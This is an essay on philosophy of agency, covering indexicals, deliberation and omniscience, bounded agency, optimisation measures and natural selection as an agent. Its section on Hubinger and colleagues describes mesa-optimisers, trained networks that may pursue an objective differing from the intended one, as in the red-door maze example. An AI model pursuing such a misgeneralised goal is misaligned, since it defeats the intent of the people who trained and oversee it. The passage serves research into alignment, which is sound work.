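Perry had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess. He would have expressed his new belief as "I am making a mess". Words like "I", "now" and "this", whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where, are called indexicals. Perry considered the "I" essential because the explanation of why he stopped fails without it. "He came to believe that John Perry was making a mess" does not explain why he stopped unless he also believed that he was John Perry. He might have seen himself in a mirror, taken the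 reflection for somebody else, and said truly of that person, "He is making a mess", in which case he would have walked faster instead of stopping.

The other examples concern time and place. A professor knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only after realising that it starts now. A man who wrote a hiking guide is lost in the wilderness it describes. He knows which trail leads out, but cannot set off until he believes that this is the trail.

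The argument from these cases to a general claim about action goes roughly as follows:

1. The shopper wants the mess to stop and has true beliefs, under various descriptions, about the person making it.
2. None of those beliefs leads him to check his own trolley.
3. Given the same desires, the belief "I am making a mess" does.
4. A name or description can replace "I" in the explanation only if he also believes "I am that person", which brings the indexical back.
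5. So beliefs without indexicals cannot fully explain what he does.
6. Every agent acts from some position at some time, so no action has a full explanation that leaves out the agent's self-locating beliefs.

Step 6, which generalises from a few human cases to every possible action, is the weakest. Perry's own conclusion was about belief. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state of mind and will probably check their trolley, although each has a belief about a different person. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state. He could therefore deny that any facts are accessible to only one person, and hold instead that people differ in how they believe things about a shared world.

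### The two gods

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who know which possible world they live in, and therefore every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two it is.

The gods already know every true proposition about their world, so Lewis concluded that some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions. He proposed that believing something means ascribing a property to oneself. Someone who believes that it is raining in Paris ascribes to themselves the property of living in a world where it is raining there. A god who learned that it lived on the tallest mountain would ascribe to itself the property of living there, which would locate it within its world.

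Lewis argued that telling the gods which world is theirs would not tell them which mountain they live on. He was replying to the possible objection that the gods are missing a fact after all, because there may be another world exactly like theirs except that the gods have changed places. Even if they knew which of the two worlds was theirs, it would still contain two mountains, and each god could be living on either.

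It is less clear that a god could fail to know which of the two it is. Lewis suggested that the gods might be unable to tell which perspective is theirs because they see every part of the world equally well. But they also throw things, and a god that could feel its own arm moving could identify itself by noticing what it threw. The example therefore seems to require that each god be no more aware of its own movements than of the other's. Such gods would have locations and limited powers, but their information would not be limited to one point of view.

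Lewis's gods nevertheless have preferences. He supposed that they find their world very good and want to live in exactly that world and no other, but do not much care which god they are. If the example is coherent, preferring one world to another does not require a limited view of the world. But Lewis stipulated these wants, and anyone who thinks that wanting requires a limited view can reject the stipulation.

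Some preferences depend on having a place in the world. In an example Lewis borrowed from Perry, a man with amnesia, Rudolf Lingens, is lost in a library at Stanford. Some possible worlds contain two people who could each be Lingens, for all he knows, and one of them finds the way out. Lingens wants to be the one who gets out, though he neither likes nor dislikes such a world as a whole. A being with no place in the world could rank worlds but could not have this kind of preference.

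Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) is about the attempt to describe the world from no particular position. Nagel thought that even a complete description of this kind seems to leave out which of the people in it is oneself. Lewis had already accepted that something is missing from such descriptions but denied that this makes them misleading, just as a map without a "you are here" dot does not misrepresent the countryside.

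Nagel also worried that actions seem to disappear from the detached view, which shows only events and their causes. Perry's supermarket example does not support that larger conclusion. A detached observer can fully explain why Perry stopped by recording that he entered the state in which people say "I am making a mess", though reading this record will not put anyone else into that state.

### Acting without "I"

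In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rejected the general claim that action needs a first-person viewpoint. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they argue that the well-known examples illustrate how explanations of action in general can fail when one way of referring to someone is replaced with another. Suppose Lois Lane runs to the roof because she believes Superman is there. Saying that she believed Clark Kent was there would not explain this unless she also knew that Clark Kent was Superman. This does not show that action requires thoughts about Superman and, on their argument, the well-known examples do not show that it requires first-person thoughts.

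Establishing the general claim requires showing that an explanation without indexicals can never be complete. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) gave an explanation without indexicals that they considered complete. François believes that a gunman is about to shoot François. He wants François not to be hurt, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks under the table. So François ducks. Cappelen and Dever saw no need to add that he believes "I am François".

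The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* reports an objection by Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre. Anaïs, standing nearby, may have exactly the same beliefs and the same desire about François, yet she runs for help. Those who think first-person beliefs are necessary can say that only François believes he himself is François. Cappelen and Dever instead proposed what they called the Action Inventory Model:

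- People form many intentions without indexicals in them, such as that François should duck.
- Each person also has an inventory of actions they can perform.
- When an intention matches something in the inventory, the person acts. Otherwise the intention lies idle.

François's ducking is in his own inventory but not in Anaïs's. In the model, agents also notice when an intention matches their inventory. But to notice that "François ducks" is something he can do, François would apparently have to recognise himself as François. The obvious way to avoid this is to make the matching automatic, and a robot from the 2017 paper shows how that could work.

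Cappelen and Dever considered a robot, Robbie, that uses cameras, microphones and satellite positioning to build a map centred on the middle of the Earth. The map shows Robbie as one object among others, labelled R. To put a book on a table, the program finds the book nearest to R, signals the motors to move R to it, and then moves the book. Robbie is also given target maps and programmed to change the world to match them. Cappelen and Dever held that Robbie then acts without any first-person representation. They added that if "first-person" just means whatever representation is enough to produce action, the claim that action requires it becomes true by definition.

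Yet R is unlike the other labels. If the coordinates of one book are wrong, Robbie fails to pick up that book, but if a fault puts R on another robot across the room, Robbie will plan almost every movement from the wrong starting point. Robbie needs no belief about the connection between R and its own motors, because the designers built that connection into the machine. Robbie is therefore a good counterexample to the view that acting requires a thought containing "I". The example does not show that something can act without a standpoint, because Robbie's sensors and arms are in particular places and the program works only if it takes account of where they are.

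Cappelen and Dever agree that if a creature can affect only what is near it, its position relative to its target matters to how it acts. But they deny that the creature must represent this relationship. A baseball player catches a high ball by running so that the ball's apparent angle changes in a particular way, without having any beliefs about derivatives or tangents. Similarly, a creature's body can be built so that its position guides its movements without the creature thinking about where it is.

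Cappelen and Dever's other examples challenge the idea of a standpoint more strongly. Apple can launch a phone because it wants a larger share of the market, even though it is unclear where Apple is and the company may have no beliefs about itself as itself. Its employees do have first-person thoughts, but they consider these irrelevant if the action is Apple's. This reply is less convincing than in Robbie's case, because Apple cannot act unless particular employees know what their own jobs are.

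Their most extreme example is a god who can make something so just by intending it. A person who wants a beer from the fridge has to know where the fridge is in relation to them, whereas the god intends that there be a beer on the table, and there is one. On this account, we need to keep track of where we are because our powers reach only a short distance, which is an instance of the explanatory claim.

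Time is harder to do without than place or identity. Something must make the professor leave at noon instead of at eleven. It could be an alarm rather than a belief about the present, but it must respond to the current time, although a god outside time might not need such a mechanism.

The dispute continues. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) explained what he had meant by "essential indexicals" and maintained that they exist, at least in that sense.

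### Predicting one's own choice

Another argument for a limited viewpoint is based on people not knowing what they will decide. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan describes deliberation as practical reasoning aimed at choosing a course of action, and holds that it involves a sense of having alternatives. If someone already knows what they will choose, it is unclear what is left to deliberate about.

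The decision theorists Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended a stronger restriction. In 1977 Spohn proposed that an adequate theory of decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. Levi argued similarly that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. The restriction covers only present options, so agents can still assign probabilities to the weather, other people's choices and their own later choices. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, by contrast, assigns probabilities to acts as well.

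Part of the case for the restriction comes from betting. A traditional way to measure someone's confidence that something will happen is to ask what they would pay for a slip that pays a fixed sum if it does. Someone who will pay up to 60p for a slip that pays £1 has a confidence of 0.6. Suppose Ruth is deciding between a concert worth £10 to her and a film worth £8, and a friend offers to sell her a slip that pays £5 if she goes to the film. With the slip, the film is worth £13 to her, £3 more than the concert, so she should pay up to £3 for the slip. This suggests that her confidence that she will see the film is £3/£5, or 0.6.

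If the slip pays £20, the film is worth £28 to her and she should pay up to £18 for the slip, which suggests she is 0.9 confident that she will see the film. A £1 slip is worth nothing to her, since she would still go to the concert. If the friend instead offers a slip that pays £5 if she goes to the concert, she should pay the full £5, which suggests she is certain to go there. These prices reflect how much it would take to change her mind rather than a stable probability.

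Levi also had a more theoretical reason. If an agent is certain of choosing rationally and knows which options are rational, the irrational options are no longer real possibilities for that agent. Principles of rational choice would then have nothing left to exclude.

The betting argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure a person's confidence about what they will choose, but not that the person has no such confidence. A marathon runner offered a large bet on finishing may train harder as a result, but she could still have had an opinion about her chances before the offer. The philosopher James Joyce made a similar objection to Levi in 2002, arguing that beliefs about one's own decisions are real but unusual, because they tend to make themselves true. Levi's other reason assumes an agent who is certain of being rational, and few people have that certainty when deciding what to eat.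 Someone can think they will probably order the curry while still considering other dishes.

Deliberation more plausibly rules out knowing what one will choose. The philosopher Carl Ginet claimed in 1962 that it is conceptually impossible to know what one will decide before deciding it. Kapitan (1984), in *Can God Make up His Mind?*, discusses a counterexample from Philip Quinn. Smith knows that he will decide to go to a concert if White invites him, and then learns that White is going to invite him, so he can infer what he will decide. Kapitan answers that Smith has in fact already decided, and will merely confirm his decision when the invitation comes.

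Another example is harder to dismiss. A man who hates winter sports is engaged to a woman who loves skiing. He knows that his tastes will come to resemble hers and that he will decide to go skiing next winter. Kapitan suggested that the man may already intend to go, since he is so eager to please her, but this seems to depend on details the example leaves out. Kapitan was unsure that Ginet's claim was a law. He relied on the weaker claim that people who are deliberating believe they have not yet made up their minds.

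People normally find out what they will choose by choosing. A card player who cannot see the other hands is ignorant in a different way, because a better view of the table would remove that ignorance. If Ginet is right, no amount of information would let someone know their choice before making it.

### A being that knows and controls everything

An all-knowing being has no such ignorance. Kapitan (1991), in *Agency and Omniscience*, argued that it could not act intentionally. Hunt (1992), in *Omniprescient Agency*, reconstructed the argument, which in simplified form runs:

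1. A being acts only if it acquires, at some time, an intention to do something.
2. It can acquire an intention only if it regards the act as open to it.
3. It can regard the act as open only if it does not know whether it will perform it.
4. An all-knowing being always knows what it will do.
5. So an all-knowing being never acts.

An agent who regards an act as open assumes that intending it might work, that it won't happen without the intention, and that whether they will intend it is still contingent. Kapitan took "contingent" to mean that the agent's beliefs don't settle whether they will intend the act. By this definition, many acts are open to a person, but none are open to a being whose beliefs include every truth about the future.

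Quinn had suggested that God might have made every decision at the first moment of time, so there was no earlier moment when God could have known them. Kapitan replied that to decide anything even then, God would have to regard the matter as undecided. Since everything God believes is true, the matter would be undecided, so God could not have decided it at that moment.

Hunt rejected the claim that intentions must be acquired. Taking an umbrella is intentional because it depends on beliefs and desires, such as the belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry. Someone who takes one because of a hypnotist's suggestion has also acquired a tendency to take it, but does not act intentionally. If an intention is defined by how it depends on other states of mind, a being could always have had its intentions. Hunt cited William Alston's comparison with physical systems in which one quantity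 depends on others at the same instant, as the pressure of a gas depends on its temperature and volume. The intentions of a mind outside time could depend on its reasons in a similar way.

Hunt also denied that openness requires ignorance. A teacher who has decided to fail a student but has not yet entered the mark can believe that she will fail the student, that she will do so only if she keeps to her decision, and that she could still change her mind. Knowing that something will happen does not make one's part in it pointless. Whether a bomb kills someone, for example, may depend on whether they take shelter. People in London during the bombing of 1940 reportedly overlooked this when they reasoned that precautions were useless because a bomb would either kill them or not.

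The teacher has already decided, however, so her knowledge comes from her intention. A story by Alvin Goldman avoids this difficulty. In it, he finds a book of predictions that has always been right and reads that he will take his own life in five years. He believes it, but doesn't intend to do it until his life goes badly wrong. Hunt used the story to show that people can believe they will do something before they intend to do it. The story is less helpful as an example of deliberation, because if Goldman still trusts the book when the time comes, he may respond to his reasons for dying, but he is not trying to find out what he will do.

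In *The Incompatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*, Kapitan replied to Hunt that intending something presupposes an open future, which requires acknowledged ignorance of it. His argument is stronger as a case that an omniscient being cannot deliberate than as a case that it cannot intend. Deliberating means going from undecided to decided, and a being that has always known its every choice was never undecided, but no comparable argument shows that intentions must have a beginning.

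If the arguments about self-location and ignorance were both sound, a being that knew every truth about its world could never both deliberate and act on the result. Lewis's gods know that the god on the tallest mountain will throw manna at noon, but neither of them knows "I will throw manna at noon". Kapitan stressed that the knowledge which interferes with deciding is first-person knowledge, so the gods have the ignorance that deliberation is supposed to require. But they lack the self-locating belief that acting is supposed to require. If one of them learned which god it was, it would gain that belief but lose that ignorance, because it would immediately know all its own future choices.

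According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Zagzebski has proposed that God perfectly grasps the first-person perspective of every conscious being. Each of Lewis's gods could have this ability and still not know which perspective was its own. A being that controls everything just by intending it avoids this problem, because it doesn't need to locate itself in the world or work out what to do. If its intentions have no beginning, it may act without ever deliberating.

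None of this prevents it from ranking worlds. A being can rank worlds without deliberating between them, intend one without having deliberated, and fail to act on an intention for lack of power. Kapitan's argument would count against Leibniz's claim that God chose the best of all possible universes, but not against the claim that God prefers it. The exception is Samuelson's view that preferences are simply patterns of choice. On that view, a being that could never choose would have no preferences, but only because of how the view defines them.

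### Whether there is an ideal agent

Most of these arguments are about what would happen if human agents lost their limits. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) questioned whether an agent without such limits is a coherent idea. He was criticising philosophers who describe a perfect agent and then treat real people as falling short of it.

He used "agency" to mean the ability to stay on course. A gust of wind or a passing child could stop a ball kicked across a car park from reaching someone's car, but a person walking there will lean into the wind and go round the child. An agent also has to deal with reasons for giving up. A friend of his had decided to keep one day a week free, and to stay on course she had to turn down many of the urgent, reasonable demands that kept coming in and would have filled it.

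An older view in research on bounded rationality holds that the correct method is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, and that people use shortcuts, such as accepting the first option that is good enough, because the calculation takes too long. More recent work often drops the assumption that there is a correct method. Many people's preferences are too disorderly for any utility function to represent, so no option has the highest expected utility for them. Shortcuts also work well in some environments and badly in others.

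Millgram argued that the same is true of ways of being an agent:

- An agent driven by fixed goals does well until the goals stop making sense, as happens to a social climber when a revolution abolishes the nobility.
- An agent that makes plans and sticks to them does well in a stable society, but not in a failed state where planning is futile.
- An agent that does more of whatever feels good can find new goals when old ones lapse, but is vulnerable to addictive drugs.

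An ideal agent would have to stay on course everywhere, so it would sometimes have to change from one of these designs to another. Millgram compared it to Zelig, the man in Woody Allen's film who fits in wherever he goes. An agent stays on course because it has a stake in doing so, and that stake depends on its design. A goal-driven agent, for example, perseveres because of its goals, and it loses that reason to persevere if it becomes an agent without goals. Millgram concluded that we have no coherent conception of an agent that could change without limit and still be pursuing the same thing. He recommended studying particular kinds of limited agent, much as early botanists studied particular plants.

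This is a good reason not to define ordinary agency as an incomplete version of something we cannot describe. It is a weaker reason to think an unlimited agent is impossible, because a stake might survive such changes even if we don't understand how. The argument also assumes that an agent has to adapt to surroundings it does not control. A being that controlled everything would never meet a revolution or a failed state unless it wanted one, and could keep the same design forever. It is doubtful that such a being would count as an agent in Millgram's sense, but for a different reason. Nothing could push it off course, so it would have no use for the ability to stay on course.

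## Optimisation power, selection and control, 2007 to 2019

Millgram's agents stay on course when something would otherwise push them off it. Judging how well they do this means comparing what happened with what would have happened without them. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, proposed putting a number on that kind of comparison. He wanted a measure that would apply to people, machines and evolution without first settling which of them have minds.

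### Counting bits

The calculation in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from an ordering of the possible outcomes and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimising. One then adds up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. Optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of the total:

power in bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

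Each extra bit means that a result this good was half as likely to come about by chance.

Suppose Ann prefers more heads to fewer and sets out a row of ten coins, all showing heads. If the baseline is ten fair tosses, there are 1,024 equally likely rows and only one is this good, so the result scores 10 bits. If she had set out only nine heads, eleven rows would have been at least as good, and a chance of 11 in 1,024 scores about 6.5 bits.

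The optimisation power measured for the same row of ten heads depends on the preference ordering and the baseline. If Ann had wanted equal numbers of heads and tails, ten heads would tie for last place. Every possible row would be at least as good, so the probability would be 1 and the power zero. If she still preferred heads, but the observer believed that the coins were weighted to land heads nine times in ten, the probability of ten heads would be about 0.35 and the power would be only 1.5 bits.

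The score for the ball in the valley depends heavily on the baseline. The valley can be divided into 1,024 equal patches, each at a different height, with lower patches ranked as better. A ball that comes to rest in the lowest patch scores 10 bits if the baseline makes every patch equally likely, but zero if the baseline is what balls normally do on slopes.

A later review, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reads the baseline either as what we expect if we do nothing or as what we expect if we take some default action. These can differ, so a room with no heating will be cold, but it will be hot if the default is a boiler stuck on.

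The baseline can also reflect what the observer finds easy. Yudkowsky pointed out that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones that a chimpanzee would struggle to find. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue might credit its victories to one achievement, writing the program, although it had to find new moves in every game.

### Which ordering, and when to use one

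An observer who may pick any ordering can find optimisation everywhere. If you toss ten coins and then choose an ordering that ranks the exact row you got above all others, the result scores 10 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky's safeguard resembles the test Dennett used in *Real Patterns*, which is that crediting something with a goal should shorten the description of what it does. If a stranger lays out the same row of ten coins every morning for a week, listing all seven rows takes 70 bits, whereas naming the row the stranger wants takes 10, plus a few more to say that it appears every day. With a single row, crediting the stranger with a goal saves nothing, so there is no reason to think that anybody wanted that row.

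In a comment on Yudkowsky's companion essay *Optimization* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson said that we can find preferences to explain any behaviour unless we start with a narrow idea of which preferences are likely. Yudkowsky replied that most things worth calling optimisers have preferences that last longer than our observations of them, and that things of the same kind often have similar preferences. Inferring preferences this way works well for people but may reveal less about a wholly unfamiliar system. Yudkowsky thought we could still recognise such a system's good solutions to intermediate problems. For example, someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could see that they carried current superbly without knowing what the aliens used the current for.

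Yudkowsky added that we shouldn't speak of optimisation if a simpler description is enough. For example, we can describe a coin that always lands heads without saying that it wants to. Talk of goals is useful when we can predict a narrow result but not the steps towards it, as when a weak player knows that Deep Blue will win but can't predict its moves. He acknowledged that this condition depends on what the observer knows, and that a mind as powerful as Nozick's Martians might predict people's behaviour without referring to goals.

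A high score does not prove that an optimiser was at work either. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined knowing in advance that any optimiser in the area would score at least 100 bits. A score of 10 bits would then be evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

So the observer supplies the ordering and the baseline, and decides when the calculation is worth doing. The formula does not include the system's own perspective. A being without limits that always brought about the best possible outcome would get the highest possible score, so optimisation in this sense does not require a bounded perspective. The calculation becomes unclear only if that being also created everything, because it is hard to say how probable each world would have been if nothing had created one.

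### Many candidates or one path

Yudkowsky's formula treats every optimiser as if it picked one outcome from a range of possibilities. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argued that this conflates optimisers that actually try out many possibilities with very different ones, for which the possibilities are only things that might have happened.

His example of selection is simulated annealing, a computer search method. Suppose a courier firm uses it to choose the order of ten deliveries. The program calculates the length of one route, swaps two stops and calculates the length again. It usually keeps the shorter route, but early on it sometimes keeps a longer one to avoid getting stuck on a route that no single swap can shorten. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, so finding the single shortest route amounts to about 21.8 bits of optimisation compared with a random choice. The program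 can try any order at any time and calculate its length, and trying one doesn't change the length of another. Trying bad routes does no harm, because the driver uses only the final one.

Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which makes only one flight. Each turn changes where the missile is and therefore which later turns can still bring it to the target. Its sensors provide partial feedback during the flight, but the full result is known only when it is too late to change anything.

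If the missile hits an aircraft, it is unclear how many bits that is worth. An observer could compare it with a missile whose fins move at random or with one whose fins are locked, and would get different answers. The missile may not contain an ordering of outcomes either, in which case the observer has to infer one or supply it. Demski concluded that measuring the power of a selection process is fairly objective, whereas measuring that of a controller is very subjective. (He later made a more general criticism of the baseline.)

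A controller can have a target without ranking all the other outcomes. *On Goal-Models*, a 2026 essay that builds on Demski's distinction, gives the example of a rocket fixed on a target, which keeps checking and correcting its course without working out how bad it would be to miss in each direction. If a preference is an ordering, the rocket's ordering has at most two levels, with a hit at the top and every kind of miss tied below it.

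### From bottle caps to chess programs

Demski asked when a controller becomes an agent, and compared five things:

- A bottle cap does its job reliably, but it has no real sensors and no means of acting.
- A thermostat senses an error and corrects it. Actual thermostats contain a setting, but a more complicated device could do the same kind of thing without any one part that represents the target.
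- A plant is like a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings, with no apparent target inside it.
- A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is. Demski thought that it probably calculates its course from a formula instead of comparing alternatives.
- A chess program considers a great many moves before making one.

He thought that things start to seem like agents somewhere before the chess program, though he didn't say exactly where.

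The chess program belongs to both of Demski's categories. It plays one game and can't take back its moves, so it is a controller. To choose each move, it examines many possible continuations and evaluates them, which is selection. Demski noted that using selection inside a controller is the best way we know to make it powerful. But the program searches within its own model of the game, so if it badly overvalues its knights, it may be excellent at finding the moves it rates highest and still lose the actual game.

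Selection can also produce controllers. Engineers may test thousands of settings for a robot's controller in a simulator, and natural selection has produced animals that steer themselves. Even a search is somewhat like a controller, because each candidate it tests uses computing time that it can't get back. Some programs therefore model which candidates are likely to be good before choosing what to test next.

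Demski considered several ways to make the distinction precise, and each had exceptions. One was that selection requires perfect feedback on every candidate, but many search programs rely on rough estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Another was that in selection, one choice does not affect the value of later ones. That is also true of a gambler choosing between slot machines with fixed odds, but Demski counted this as a control problem because every pull costs real money. He preferred the idea that only the final result matters in selection, whereas every step matters in control. Natural selection is an exception even to this, because its candidates are organisms that live and die in the real world.

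Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is also hard to classify. It repeatedly adjusts a single network in whichever direction reduces its errors. Demski treated it as selection, and *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) did the same. A reader of the 2026 paper objected that the method has no pool of competing candidates. Another replied that the method in effect compares all the small changes it could make to the network next.

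Demski ended by suggesting that selection and control might be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object, though some objects suit one more than the other. We usually describe selection from the inside, by listing the options and how the process scores them, and control from the outside, by asking how well a system does in the world. But we can also ask how well the courier program's final route works on real roads, and we can look inside a missile for parts that play the role of beliefs and goals. He admitted he was still somewhat confused about this.

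His doubt seems right about the chess program, but it goes too far if it means that there is no real difference between the courier program and the missile. The program generates thousands of routes and the missile flies only once, whoever is describing them.

Control also usually requires a bounded perspective, while selection does not. A controller acts from where it is, based on what it has detected so far. Demski described an extreme case of selection in which evaluating options is so easy that a process can check all of them and output the best. This is close to what Leibniz thought God did with the possible universes.

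### An optimiser with a search inside

Demski was responding to a stricter definition proposed by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They exclude bottle caps because good results alone do not make something an optimiser. The definition also excludes thermostats, plants and any missile that steers by formula. A chess program qualifies if it searches ahead, but not if it looks up its moves in a table, even if it plays identically.

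Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. Training a neural network is a search for settings that score well on an objective the programmers chose. The resulting network may just apply useful rules, or it may carry out its own search with its own objective. They call a network that does its own search a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta".

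In one of their examples, programmers train a program to reach the door in each of a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. A program that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will do equally well in these mazes. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the two programs will go to different places. The same behaviour can therefore fit two goals, and new circumstances may reveal which one the program has.

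Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is the objective a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Arguably even a brick has one, since we can give it a score of 1 for doing whatever it does and 0 for anything else. Ann's coins raised the same problem. They avoid it by asking which objective the system actually uses to choose its outputs. The answer depends much less on the observer, although someone still has to work out which part of a network represents an objective, and this may not be obvious.

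Requiring search would be too narrow as a definition of having goals. An all-knowing being that already knew the best plan would not need to search for it, and so would not be an optimiser. A chess program would likewise stop being an optimiser once it knew the best move in every position. Defining purpose by negative feedback excluded the well-informed heating controller in the same way. Limited systems need search, just as they need the working out that Block's look-up table avoids, and this supports the explanatory claim rather than the constitutive one.

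Hubinger and colleagues were interested in machines that might competently pursue the wrong objective. They assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but noted in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an analogy. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for how well they spread their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, follow rules that evolution has built into them, but humans also search for ways to get what they want, and few want above all to spread their genes. Someone who decides not to have children, for example, is pursuing a goal of their own. Hubinger and colleagues warned that the analogy would not hold up under intense scrutiny. For one thing, evolution may not meet their own definition of an optimiser, because no part of it explicitly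 represents fitness.

### Natural selection without a selector

Natural selection seems the clearest example of optimisation without a point of view. It has produced eyes and wings, which would almost never form if matter were arranged at random, yet nobody surveys the options or foresees the results. Darwin found it hard to write about the process without suggesting that someone does. *Natural selection according to Darwin* (2022) recounts that he described it in the first edition of the *Origin of Species* as "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation.

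Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* (2007) argues against imagining any such overseer. Genes that cause more copies of themselves to exist become more common, "like water flowing downhill". In the human eye, the nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and pass back through them, which leaves a blind spot. An engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves at the same time. A mutation that made only one of these changes would blind the animal, so the mutation would die out even if it were a step towards a better eye.

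Foxes evolve to catch rabbits while rabbits evolve to escape foxes, and Yudkowsky concluded that there are as many "evolutions" as there are breeding populations, rather than one process with one aim. He still called evolution an optimisation process because it hits such small targets among the possible outcomes. He also called it stupid, because he measured intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used, and evolution uses enormous amounts of time and material.

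Dennett thought we could nevertheless apply the intentional stance to natural selection. He reasoned from behaviour that makes sense for reasons the animal doesn't grasp, and *Nature's Mind* (2005) applies this reasoning to ants. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, which keeps it clean. They are only reacting to a chemical, oleic acid, and have no idea of death or hygiene. There is still a reason for the behaviour, since colonies that removed their dead did better. Dennett wrote that the one who recognised this reason was Mother Nature, "that is to say: nobody", and he called such reasons free-floating rationales.

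These rationales can support predictions. If the only predators in an area are bats, Dennett would not expect moths there to have false eyes on their wings, since bats hunt mostly by sound. *Nature's Mind* goes further and suggests that if dead ants gave off a different chemical, living ants would probably have evolved to react to that one. A reader replied that the ants might have evolved a completely different strategy.

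Dennett conceded much of this point in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), agreeing that selection can only filter the variants that happen to arise, so nothing guarantees that a useful trait will appear. But he denied that this makes selection completely different from an engineer. He argued that some engineers are creatures of habit who adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them, and that they differ from more brilliant engineers only in degree.

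Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objected that the intentional stance normally relies on beliefs as well as desires, but Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation, since she simply does what she "desires". Natural selection can't be misinformed, as the cat at the empty mousehole is, because it has no standpoint from which things could look different from how they are.

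### Organisms as agents, and selection as one

In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha separated two practices that biologists often mix. One is to treat an organism as an agent. In an example from Robert Wilson's review of the book, a cactus has the goal of surviving, and its spines are part of its strategy. The other is to treat natural selection itself as an agent that chooses between variants. Okasha thought the first practice was often justified but the second tended to cause confusion.

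He held that treating an organism as an agent works only if it has what he called unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's own fitness. This unity can fail, as in some flowering plants where genes in the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, stop the plant from making pollen. Plants usually pass on their mitochondria through seeds rather than pollen, so these genes can spread even though the plant loses one way to reproduce. Male sterility therefore makes sense as a goal of those genes rather than of the plant. Wilson objected that human beings are often at odds with themselves and are still agents, so unity must be a matter of degree.

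Unity of purpose is also different from having a limited point of view. An organism has both, but an all-powerful being could have perfect unity of purpose without those limits, and a divided committee has many limits but no unity of purpose.

Treating selection as an agent usually means crediting it with the goal of maximising fitness. Okasha found no general theoretical justification for claiming that selection maximises fitness. Biologists have to investigate whether it has done so in a particular case. Veit (2021) describes in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* how the biologist Andy Gardner replied that a theorem the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930 identifies the individual organism as an agent that maximises its fitness. Okasha answered that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Veit sided with Okasha about treating selection as an agent, while the philosopher Hannah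 Rubin defended the practice.

A simple model shows why it is risky to assume that selection maximises fitness. Suppose that animals in a large population meet in random pairs, that each either cooperates or defects, and that offspring behave like their parents. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

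If the share of cooperators is p, a cooperator gets 3p on average and a defector gets 5p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 1 + 4p. The defector is ahead by 1 + p, whatever the value of p, so defectors keep spreading once a mutation has introduced them. The average for the whole population is 1 + 3p − p², which falls as cooperators become rarer:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Population average |
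|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | none present | 3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | none present | 1 | 1 |

In every generation, selection favours the animals that have more offspring, and the population ends up with the lowest average in the table. The example leaves out competition between groups, which could favour cooperation. Okasha told the physicist Sean Carroll in *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution* that groups of altruists may do better than selfish groups, but free riders will tend to do better than altruists within each group.

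The share of defectors increases throughout, which someone could cite in defence of treating selection as an agent. Selection would score well by Yudkowsky's formula if we used that share as the ordering. But we would be choosing the ordering from the result, and we would learn nothing from it about what selection favours in other situations. In some cases no ordering will work. *Optimization* mentions that gene variant A may displace B, which displaces C, which displaces A. A population that completes this cycle is back where it began, so it can't have moved up a ranking at every step. Yudkowsky accepted that a process in such a cycle isn't optimising.

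These examples count against crediting selection with a lasting preference for high average fitness, or for any other single thing, but they don't show that the animals lack preferences. Two people who play the prisoner's dilemma for money may both defect and get 1 each, although both would rather have had 3. Each player has definite preferences, but the pair has no preference of its own that controls what the pair does.

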